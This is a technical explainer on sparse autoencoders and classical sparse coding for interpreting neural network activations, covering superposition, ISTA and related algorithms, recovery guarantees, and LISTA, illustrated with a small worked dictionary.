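# Sparse autoencoders, sparse coding and attention over learned dictionaries

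## Dictionaries, sparse codes, sparse autoencoders and attention

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each vector stands for something a person can recognise. The method is based on sparse coding, which came out of vision research in the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder's arithmetic is similar to that of attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models.

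A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called an activation. An image model's layers do the same for each patch of an image. We write an activation as x and its number of entries as d.

The easiest way to find out what x contains would be to interpret its entries, the neurons, one at a time. This sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a well-known neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like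 these are called polysemantic.

### Concepts as directions, and more of them than dimensions

Two hypotheses suggest a better unit than the neuron. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in the d-dimensional space of its activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as

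x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

where aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ says how strongly the input shows that concept. Working out whether a text concerns tennis may take many layers of non-linear computation. The hypothesis is only about how the network stores the answer. A familiar piece of evidence, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite, comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result corresponds to "queen".

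Under the superposition hypothesis, M is also larger than d. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because one concept's presence also moves the activation slightly along the directions of others. If each concept is rare, few are present at once and the interference stays small.

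Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement, at least in very small networks. Their networks compressed a vector f of artificial features into a shorter vector h = Wf and rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one case, the network compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually non-zero, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When most features were zero most of the time, it represented more than two features and let their directions overlap. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

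Garg and colleagues proved bounds on how much a layer could store in this way when at most k of the M features are non-zero at a time. If the decoder may use any procedure, older results from compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements) show that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(M/k) is enough. If each feature must be readable through one inner product with a fixed probe vector bᵢ, the requirement grows roughly with the square of k. On the order of (k²/log k)·log(M/k) dimensions are then necessary, and on the order of k²·log M suffice. In both cases the requirement grows only logarithmically with M, so for a fixed k the number of features that fit grows exponentially with d, though linear reading reduces how many can be non-zero together.

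The reason is that applying bᵢ to the activation gives the sum over j of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), so every other feature that is present leaks into the measurement, and up to k leaks can add up. The proof also shows that a feature's probe bᵢ can differ from its direction aᵢ, but bᵢ has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. A sparse autoencoder reads features with this kind of probe plus a bias and an activation function, which do not help much.

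Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that if a network stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy case in which four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token and a single neuron is either on or off. The average prediction loss is ¾·ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary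 models.

Neither hypothesis is settled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims that differ on which representations count as the same. Some features may also need more than one direction. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites the finding that GPT-2's learned vectors for positions in a text form a helix. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend the idea that activations have true building blocks, but they concede that there is much reason for scepticism, since autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn different features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. The method can be useful in either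 case, but its results should be interpreted differently.

### Dictionaries and codes

The vocabulary for using these ideas is older than language models. A *dictionary* is a learned set of M vectors from which one rebuilds activations. Each vector in it is an *atom*, and the matrix D has the atoms as its columns. A *code* is the list z of M coefficients that says how much of each atom to use, so that

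x ≈ Dz.

A *feature*, which some papers call a latent or concept, is one atom together with the pattern of inputs on which its coefficient is non-zero. A dictionary is *overcomplete* if it has more atoms than dimensions (M > d), which superposition requires.

Overcompleteness brings a difficulty with it. There are d equations and M unknowns, so an activation that has one exact code generally has infinitely many, and something has to select among them. Sparse coding selects by preferring codes with few non-zero entries. Two measures of this recur. L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. L0 is the quantity people care about, but finding the code with the smallest L0 is in general computationally intractable, so most methods minimise a cost with L1 in its place:

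‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the positive number λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a smaller L1 norm. *Sparse coding* means solving this problem separately for each x with D held fixed, and *dictionary learning* means finding D from data.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) applied an objective of this form to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest, and learned 192 atoms. Nearly all of the atoms were small, oriented patterns of light and dark, each at its own place and scale, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Principal component analysis, the standard method of the time, yields perpendicular patterns spread across the whole patch, and few of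 them resemble anything in the cortex. Three sparsity penalties, the absolute value and two smoother functions, gave qualitatively similar atoms. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) pointed out that when atoms overlap, the code is a nonlinear function of the input because it uses only the atoms needed to represent that input, although the reconstruction is still a linear function of the code.

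### An example with four atoms

A dictionary small enough to check by hand has d = 3 and M = 4:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.825), d₄ = (0, 0, 1)

All four atoms have length one, d₃ up to rounding. Let the input be x = (2, 1, 0). An exact code has to satisfy one equation per dimension:

z₁ + 0.4z₃ = 2

z₂ + 0.4z₃ = 1

0.825z₃ + z₄ = 0

Suppose the coefficients must be non-negative, as in most sparse autoencoders. In the last equation, two non-negative terms add up to zero, so z₃ and z₄ must both be zero. The other equations then give z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, so the only exact non-negative code is (2, 1, 0, 0), with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.

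If coefficients could be negative, (2 − 0.4t, 1 − 0.4t, t, −0.825t) would be an exact code for every number t. The code with t = 0 would still be the sparsest, because every other one has at least three non-zero entries and a larger L1 norm.

For other inputs, the sign constraint is not enough to determine a unique code. If the input is d₃ itself, both (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.825) reconstruct it exactly with no negative entries. Only sparsity distinguishes them. The first code has one non-zero entry and an L1 norm of 1, while the second has three non-zero entries and an L1 norm of 1.625.

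The vector d₃ overlaps with d₁, d₂ and d₄, with inner products of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.825 respectively. An input made from only d₁ and d₂ therefore points partly along d₃, even though its code doesn't use d₃. This is a small example of interference, which a method for finding codes has to deal with.

### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder that code has M entries, usually many more than the input, and training pushes most of them to zero. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder is

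z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

the decoder is

x̂ = Dz + b_dec,

and training minimises, on average over a large set of activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per atom, and row i serves as the probe for feature i. The encoder takes the inner product of this row with the activation (after subtracting the offset b_dec), adds a bias, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This gives the coefficient zᵢ. The decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient and sums the results. The loss is the same as in sparse coding, apart from the offset, but the encoder predicts z with one matrix multiplication and one threshold instead of solving an optimization problem for each input.

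A network could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every atom. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the atoms' length at one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom. Cunningham and colleagues also set W_enc to the transpose of D, so that the same vector is used to detect a feature and to rebuild it. They report no loss of performance from this on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, but some loss inside the feed-forward layers. Most later autoencoders keep the two matrices separate.

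Sparse autoencoders existed well before anyone applied them to language models. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes a version that keeps only the k largest entries of each code. Earlier sparsity penalties often applied to each unit's average activity over the training data, which does not guarantee a sparse code for any particular input.

Two papers extended this work to language models a decade later, in 2023. Bricken and colleagues collected eight billion activations from a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms and studied the one with 4,096 atoms most closely. After trying several classical algorithms for dictionary learning, they chose the autoencoder because it scales to that much data, and because a stronger optimiser might recover features that the model itself cannot access. One of their features responds to Arabic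 script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron behaves like it. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models with several layers, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. By 2024 Templeton and colleagues had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with fewer than 300 atoms active on an average token.

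### Attention

Attention also computes a weighted sum of vectors. It takes a query q, a set of keys k₁, k₂, … and one value vᵢ for each key. The inner product of the query with a key, divided by √d, is that key's score, where d now stands for the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the output is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. With many queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the whole operation is

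softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

In a language model the queries, keys and values all come from the tokens of the text, and attention is how information moves from one token to another.

Attention resembles the autoencoder if we treat x as the query, the rows of W_enc as the keys, and the atoms as the values. In both, inner products determine how much of each value enters the sum. But the autoencoder uses the same keys and values for every input after training, while a language model's attention layers compute theirs from the text. The weights also differ. Attention's softmax makes every weight positive and the total equal to one, so raising one key's score lowers the other weights. The autoencoder's ReLU treats each score separately, sets many weights to exactly zero and doesn't limit their total. Softmax could not return the code (2, 1, 0, 0) from the four-atom example, because that code has two zeros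 and sums to 3.

### Measuring the error

Two ratios express how far the reconstructions x̂ are from the activations x. The normalised mean squared error, NMSE, divides the total squared error by the total squared length of the data:

NMSE = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, divides the same error by the variance, which measures the data from their mean x̄:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

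Lower is better for both FVU and NMSE. An autoencoder that always returned the mean activation would have an FVU of 1. If the four-atom code for x = (2, 1, 0) kept only its first entry, the reconstruction would be (2, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. The squared length of x is 5, so the NMSE would be 0.2. The two measures agree when the mean is zero. When the mean is far from zero, NMSE is smaller and can make the reconstruction seem better than it is, because reproducing the mean alone accounts for much of the data's squared length. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus FVU. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

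Either number means little without the L0, since more active atoms nearly always reduce the error. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, unexplained variance rose smoothly as the number of active features fell. The curve had no kink to mark a natural stopping point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

Squared error also weights all directions in the activation equally, but the language model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also substitute x̂ for x at one layer, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how much its next-token prediction loss increases. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47.

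## How classical sparse coding infers codes and learns a dictionary

Most of the theory of sparse coding is about finding codes for a fixed dictionary, which is much easier than learning the dictionary. Papers on it usually write the cost with a factor of one half,

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which simplifies the derivatives. The minimising code is the same as before if λ is also halved.

### The most probable code

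Minimising this cost is the same as finding the most probable code under a simple model of the data. Suppose each input equals Dz plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry. Suppose also that the coefficients are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/s), with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the input is proportional to

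exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖z‖₁/s).

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by σ² gives the cost above, with λ = σ²/s. λ is therefore larger when the data are noisier or the prior is more tightly concentrated around zero. Olshausen and Field pointed out this interpretation in 1996. The penalty in their main experiment, log(1 + z²), corresponds to a Cauchy prior.

The zeros in the inferred code come from choosing the single most probable code. A draw from the Laplace prior is almost never exactly zero, so the prior itself does not imply that most concepts are absent. The prior also treats coefficients as independent, both within an input and between neighbouring tokens, although concepts in real text tend to occur together.

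### Why L1 takes the place of L0

With L0 in the cost, finding the best code means searching over subsets of atoms, fitting the coefficients for each subset by least squares and comparing the errors. There are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 20 atoms from a dictionary of 16,384. Faster searches exist, but Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on every instance unless P equals NP. They suggest that exact search is realistic only below about 30 atoms.

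The difficulty comes from overlap between atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, the best code with k non-zero entries is easy to find by taking the inner product of x with every atom and keeping the k largest in absolute value.

Replacing L0 with L1 makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. L1 still produces exact zeros. For a single coefficient z, we minimise ½(β − z)² + λ|z|, where β is the value that would fit the data best. The solution moves β towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is at most λ. This operation is called *soft thresholding*. A squared penalty, (λ/2)z², would give β/(1 + λ), which is zero only when β is. Mairal and colleagues compare the penalties to physical forces. The L1 penalty pulls a coefficient towards zero with the same strength however small it gets, while the pull of the squared penalty weakens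 as the coefficient shrinks.

Soft thresholding sets small coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. L1 is also only a proxy for L0, and the two have no strict relation for a general dictionary. Raising λ usually makes the code sparser, but Mairal and colleagues plot a case in which it makes the code denser. Penalties that rise more steeply near zero are closer to L0, but they are not convex.

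### ISTA and FISTA

With overlapping atoms there is no formula for the minimum, so one has to approach it in steps. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, repeats two operations:

1. Move the code in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, by replacing z with z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz), where η is the step size.
2. Soft-threshold every coefficient by ηλ.

The vector x − Dz is the *residual*, the part of the input that the current code doesn't reconstruct. Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains the residual's inner products with the atoms. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, proved that this kind of procedure converges to a minimiser. Their threshold is half the penalty weight because their objective doesn't multiply the squared error by one half.

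This example applies the steps to the four-atom dictionary from the previous section. The input is again x = (2, 1, 0), with λ = 0.1 and η = ½. Coefficients must be non-negative, so the threshold also sets every negative value to zero. ISTA converges for any step size below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. That eigenvalue is about 2 here, so the limit is about 1 and η = ½ is small enough.

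The code starts at zero, so the residual is x itself, and its inner products with the atoms are 2, 1, 1.2 and 0. Halving these and subtracting 0.05 gives the code (0.95, 0.45, 0.55, 0). The reconstruction is (1.17, 0.67, 0.454), which leaves a residual of (0.83, 0.33, −0.454), whose inner products with the atoms are 0.83, 0.33, 0.09 and −0.454. The second step raises z₁ and z₂ substantially, while z₃ falls slightly because the threshold subtracts more than the gradient step adds.

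| Step | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.315 | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.685 | 0.717 | 0.268 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.849 | 0.850 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.894 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 1.900 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

According to a lemma in Mairal and colleagues' survey, a code minimises the cost exactly when the residual's inner product with each atom is λ if the atom's coefficient is positive, −λ if it is negative, and between −λ and λ if it is zero. The limit leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.1, 0), whose inner products with the four atoms are 0.1, 0.1, 0.08 and 0, so the limit minimises the cost. Both of its non-zero coefficients are 0.1 below those of the exact code (2, 1, 0, 0) because the L1 penalty shrinks them.

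Beck and Teboulle published FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, in 2009. It takes each gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After n steps, the objective is guaranteed to be within a constant times 1/n² of its minimum, compared with 1/n for ISTA, and each step takes almost the same amount of computation. In the four-atom example, FISTA brings z₃ to zero at the seventh step, and ISTA does so at the fifteenth.

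### Explaining away

At the start of the example, d₃ has a larger inner product with the input than d₂ (1.2 against 1), but d₂ ends with a coefficient of 0.9 and d₃ with zero. This happens because the overlap between d₃ and the input lies entirely along d₁ and d₂, so once those two atoms account for it, little is left for d₃ to represent.

Statisticians call this *explaining away*. A fever is evidence for malaria, but much weaker evidence once the doctor knows that the patient has flu. In sparse coding, the effect depends on comparing atoms with the residual rather than the input. No single threshold on the original inner products (2, 1, 1.2 and 0) would keep d₁ and d₂ and reject d₃, which is the difficulty for an encoder that has only one pass.

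The locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen published in 2008, makes the effect explicit. It gives each atom an internal value uᵢ and computes the coefficient by thresholding, zᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ, 0) in the non-negative case. The internal value changes continuously, at a rate proportional to

dᵢᵀx − uᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} (dᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ.

The first term is atom i's inner product with the input. The sum subtracts the coefficient of every other active atom, multiplied by that atom's overlap with atom i. In the example, the values settle at u = (2, 1, 0.08, 0). The third value is 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.9 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so z₃ is zero. The code is the same as ISTA's.

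The design suits a network of neurons, in which active units inhibit units with similar atoms. Olshausen and Field had already written their inference as an equation with the same drive and inhibition terms, though with a smooth penalty instead of the threshold. They also measured their model units' responses to single spots of light at every position. The responses closely resembled the atoms but were more selective, a difference they attribute to sparsification.

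### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds the code one atom at a time, without the L1 penalty. At each step it finds the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest, adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual.

For x = (2, 1, 0), matching pursuit first selects d₁, with a coefficient of 2. This leaves a residual of (0, 1, 0), whose inner product is 1 with d₂ and only 0.4 with d₃, so it next selects d₂, with a coefficient of 1. The residual is then zero, and matching pursuit returns the exact code (2, 1, 0, 0) in two steps, with no shrinkage. Picking the two atoms with the largest inner products with x would instead have selected d₁ and d₃.

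The weakness of matching pursuit is that it chooses the first atom without considering later choices. For example, the input (0, 1, 1) is exactly d₂ + d₄. Its inner product is 1 with each of those atoms but 1.225 with d₃, which lies between them. Matching pursuit therefore picks d₃ first, then d₂, and still has a squared error of 0.24 after two steps. A common variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares after every step, but it never discards an atom, so it cannot undo the mistaken choice of d₃.

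### Learning the dictionary

When the dictionary is unknown, the same cost, summed over a set of inputs, has to determine both the atoms and the codes:

minimise Σ (½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁) over D and all the codes, with ‖dⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for every atom.

The problem is convex in either the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Most methods therefore alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, which doesn't guarantee finding the global minimum.

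Olshausen and Field computed codes for a batch of image patches and then moved every atom a little way along the gradient:

dⱼ ← dⱼ + η · average of zⱼ(x − Dz).

Each atom moves towards the residuals of the inputs that use it, in proportion to its coefficient. For instance, with the code (1.9, 0.9, 0, 0) and residual (0.1, 0.1, 0), d₁ moves by η(0.19, 0.19, 0), d₂ moves by η(0.09, 0.09, 0), and d₃ and d₄ do not move.

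Atoms need a length limit because this update lengthens every active atom. When a code minimises the objective, each active atom's inner product with the residual has size λ and the same sign as its coefficient, so the update has a component of ηλ|zⱼ| along the atom. Without a limit, the atoms would grow indefinitely and the penalty would lose its effect, as in an autoencoder. Most methods rescale atoms to a length of at most one. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the lengths to keep the variance of every coefficient equal.

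They updated the atoms after every 100 patches, and the dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates. Compared with the random atoms they had started from, the learned atoms reduced the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised its kurtosis, which is high for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails, from 7 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images. Before turning to photographs, they had tried the method on three artificial data sets built from known sparse components. It recovered the components each time, including in a set whose components overlapped.

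K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, makes larger changes to the atoms. It first finds codes with a fixed maximum number of non-zero entries, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit. Then it updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the inputs whose codes use that atom and subtracts the other atoms' contributions from them. A singular value decomposition of the remainder gives the new atom, which has length one, and the coefficients that together fit the remainder best. Because each update involves only inputs that already use the atom, the codes stay as sparse as before.

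K-SVD goes through the whole training set in every round, which is impractical for very large collections. Online dictionary learning, by Mairal, Bach, Ponce and Sapiro, draws one input or a small batch at a time, computes the code z for each input x, and adds the products zzᵀ and xzᵀ to two running totals. The method can refit the atoms from these totals alone, so it can discard each input after using it. It still has to solve an optimisation problem to compute each input's code.

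### When the code is unique

These procedures wouldn't help much in interpreting a network if several equally sparse codes reconstructed the same activation. Whether this can happen depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with at most k non-zero entries both reconstruct x, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and D maps it to zero. No such difference exists if the spark is greater than 2k, so x then has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries.

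In the four-atom dictionary, d₃ = 0.4d₁ + 0.4d₂ + 0.825d₄ and any three atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 4. This guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom. Codes with two active atoms may not be unique. For example, the input (0.4, 0.4, 0) equals both 0.4d₁ + 0.4d₂ and d₃ − 0.825d₄. The second code has a negative coefficient. If all coefficients must be non-negative, no input has two different codes that each use two or fewer atoms.

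Uniqueness does not provide a fast way of finding the code. A stronger condition does. A dictionary has the *restricted isometry property* of order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code with at most s non-zero entries. In other words, D nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. If this holds at order 2k with δ below 1, codes with k active atoms are unique. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites the classical result that with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, L1 minimisation is certain to find the code, and that noise in the input then causes only a limited error.

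The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the four-atom dictionary, d₃ and d₄ have an inner product of 0.825, so δ is at least 0.825 at order 2, and the guarantee doesn't apply even to codes with one active atom. L1 minimisation nevertheless found the right atoms for (2, 1, 0). It does less well on (0, 1, 1), the input on which matching pursuit went wrong. With λ = 0.1, the code that minimises the objective is about (0, 0.84, 0.14, 0.78), where the small coefficient on d₃ should be zero. This coefficient shrinks in proportion to λ and disappears only in the limit as λ approaches zero.

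Checking whether a large dictionary meets the conditions is also hard. Computing the spark is intractable in general, and checking the restricted isometry property directly requires examining every subset of s atoms. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k·log(M/k), but learned dictionaries are not random. Mairal and colleagues say that the atoms of learned dictionaries are too strongly correlated for these guarantees to apply, and they advise caution in treating a code as the unique description of its input. They add that identifying the right atoms is usually the hardest goal, estimating the coefficients is easier, and reconstructing the input is easiest. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a code uses the right atoms.

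### Linear and nonlinear recovery

The bounds that Garg and colleagues proved, given in the previous section, show that the number of dimensions needed to read features linearly grows roughly as k² instead of k. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) say in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has activations with 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

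These figures are rough because they equal k·ln(M/k) and (k²/ln k)·ln(M/k) with the unknown constants in front set to one. Garg and colleagues' lower bound also has a condition that, for these values of k and M, would require an allowed error above 2.2 on coefficients between −1 and 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound here. The nonlinear figure is easier to defend. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery started to succeed when the constant was about 2, which would raise the figure to about 1,840 dimensions, still well under 4,096.

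The linear figure depends a great deal on what one demands. Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every possible set of k active features, including the sets whose interference adds up in the worst way. Vompa asks for less: for any one fixed set and a randomly drawn dictionary, the readout should work with high probability. Interference terms with random signs then largely cancel, and without noise it is enough to have

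d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2M/p),

where ε is the allowed error and p the allowed probability of failure. For a million features with 100 active, an error of up to 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions. The construction in Garg and colleagues' proof, which covers all sets at once, needs about 2.6 million for the same values. With 20 active features, Vompa's formula gives about 3,060, which fits into 4,096. Whether linear reading is good enough for a real model thus depends heavily on how many features are active at once, and on whether rare failures matter.

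### Recovering the dictionary itself

All these results assume that the dictionary is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where the atoms must be estimated from the same activations as the codes.

Reordering a dictionary's atoms, or reversing an atom along with the sign of its coefficients, leaves the reconstructions unchanged, so a dictionary can be recovered only up to these changes. Four atoms, for example, allow 4! × 2⁴ = 384 equivalent solutions. Apart from that, classical results show that the data determine the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough and combine the atoms in enough different ways, though an algorithm may still fail to find it. Mairal and colleagues cite a theorem by Gribonval and others that the training objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary, with high probability, if the dictionary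 satisfies a condition similar to restricted isometry and the number of inputs exceeds a constant times dM³. With d = 512 dimensions and M = 4,096 atoms, the sizes in Bricken and colleagues' main experiment, dM³ is about 35 trillion, while they trained on eight billion activations. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Training would also have to start close enough to the right minimum to reach it.

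Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the two problems separately on artificial data, where they knew the true dictionary. They drew sparse codes, multiplied them by a random matrix with fewer rows than columns, and tested on combinations of active concepts that were absent from training. They then gave FISTA the true dictionary and used a simple classifier on its codes to predict whether a chosen concept's coefficient was above one half. The classifier was about 97% accurate at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts.

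Learning the dictionary as well, by alternating FISTA with updates to the atoms, worked much better at small scale than at large scale. With 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the average correlation between recovered and true coefficients rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. With 10,000 concepts, it was about 0.3. At 5,000 concepts, the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, so most pointed in substantially wrong directions, and no method of inferring codes can make up for that.

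## How a sparse autoencoder replaces per-input optimisation with one pass

Solving an optimisation problem for every activation takes a lot of computation at the scale of a language model. With 768 dimensions and 16,896 atoms, multiplying a vector by the dictionary matrix takes about 13 million scalar multiplications. An ISTA step needs two such products, one to compute the residual and one to compare it with the atoms, so 100 steps take about 200 times as much computation as one pass through an encoder. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers train the encoder once and then run one pass per activation. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*.

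### The encoder as one step of ISTA

An ISTA step replaces z with z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) and soft-thresholds the result by ηλ. If the code starts at zero, the term Dz vanishes. With non-negative coefficients, the first step is then

z = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ).

This is the SAE encoder, ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), with W_enc = ηDᵀ, every entry of b_enc equal to −ηλ, and b_dec = 0. An encoder whose weights are tied to the dictionary therefore performs only the first step of ISTA. Training usually gives each atom its own bias, and so its own threshold.

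Every later step of ISTA has an extra term:

z_new = ReLU(ηDᵀx + (I − ηDᵀD)z − ηλ).

The off-diagonal entries of I − ηDᵀD are −η(dᵢᵀdⱼ), so this term makes overlapping atoms inhibit each other, which produces explaining away. It is zero in the first step because no atom is active yet.

In the four-atom example with input x = (2, 1, 0), one pass with tied weights scores the atoms 2, 1, 1.2 and 0. Keeping the top two selects the wrong pair, d₁ and d₃. Even with the best coefficients for that pair, the squared error is 0.81.

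The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes an optimiser could find. We can measure it with the sparse coding cost, ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. For this input and λ = 0.1, the first ISTA step with η = ½ gives the code (0.95, 0.45, 0.55, 0), which has a cost of about 0.70. The optimal code, (1.9, 0.9, 0, 0), has a cost of 0.29, so the gap is about 0.41.

Training can change the encoder's rows and biases, but in this dictionary it cannot fully repair the unit for d₃. Ideally, the unit's row w would have a positive inner product with d₃ and no positive inner product with the other atoms. Since d₃ = 0.4d₁ + 0.4d₂ + 0.825d₄, however,

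w·d₃ = 0.4(w·d₁) + 0.4(w·d₂) + 0.825(w·d₄),

which cannot be positive if none of the three terms is. A negative bias helps a little. With w = (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −1, the unit fires for d₃ and stays at zero for d₁, d₂ or d₄ alone, as long as their coefficients are at most 1. But it also fires for d₁ + d₂.

### LISTA: training several steps

Researchers trained encoders to predict sparse codes well before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008) wanted sparse codes for recognising objects in images, where optimisation took too much computation. The encoder in their paper, *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, multiplied the input by a trained matrix and passed each entry of the result through a scaled tanh function.

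Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, pointed out two weaknesses of this design. The tanh function is steep near zero, which makes it hard to produce coefficients close to zero, so they replaced it with soft thresholding. A one-pass encoder also cannot explain away, so if two atoms represent edges at nearly the same angle, it activates both almost equally, even when one of them matches the image.

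Their solution, learned ISTA or LISTA, is a network whose layers have the form of ISTA steps. It computes

z⁽⁰⁾ = h(Wx), and then z⁽ᵗ⁾ = h(Wx + Sz⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) for t = 1, …, T,

where h soft-thresholds each entry by its own learned amount. In ISTA, W would be ηDᵀ and S would be I − ηDᵀD. LISTA learns W, S and the thresholds, and uses the same ones in every layer. With T = 0 it reduces to the one-pass encoder.

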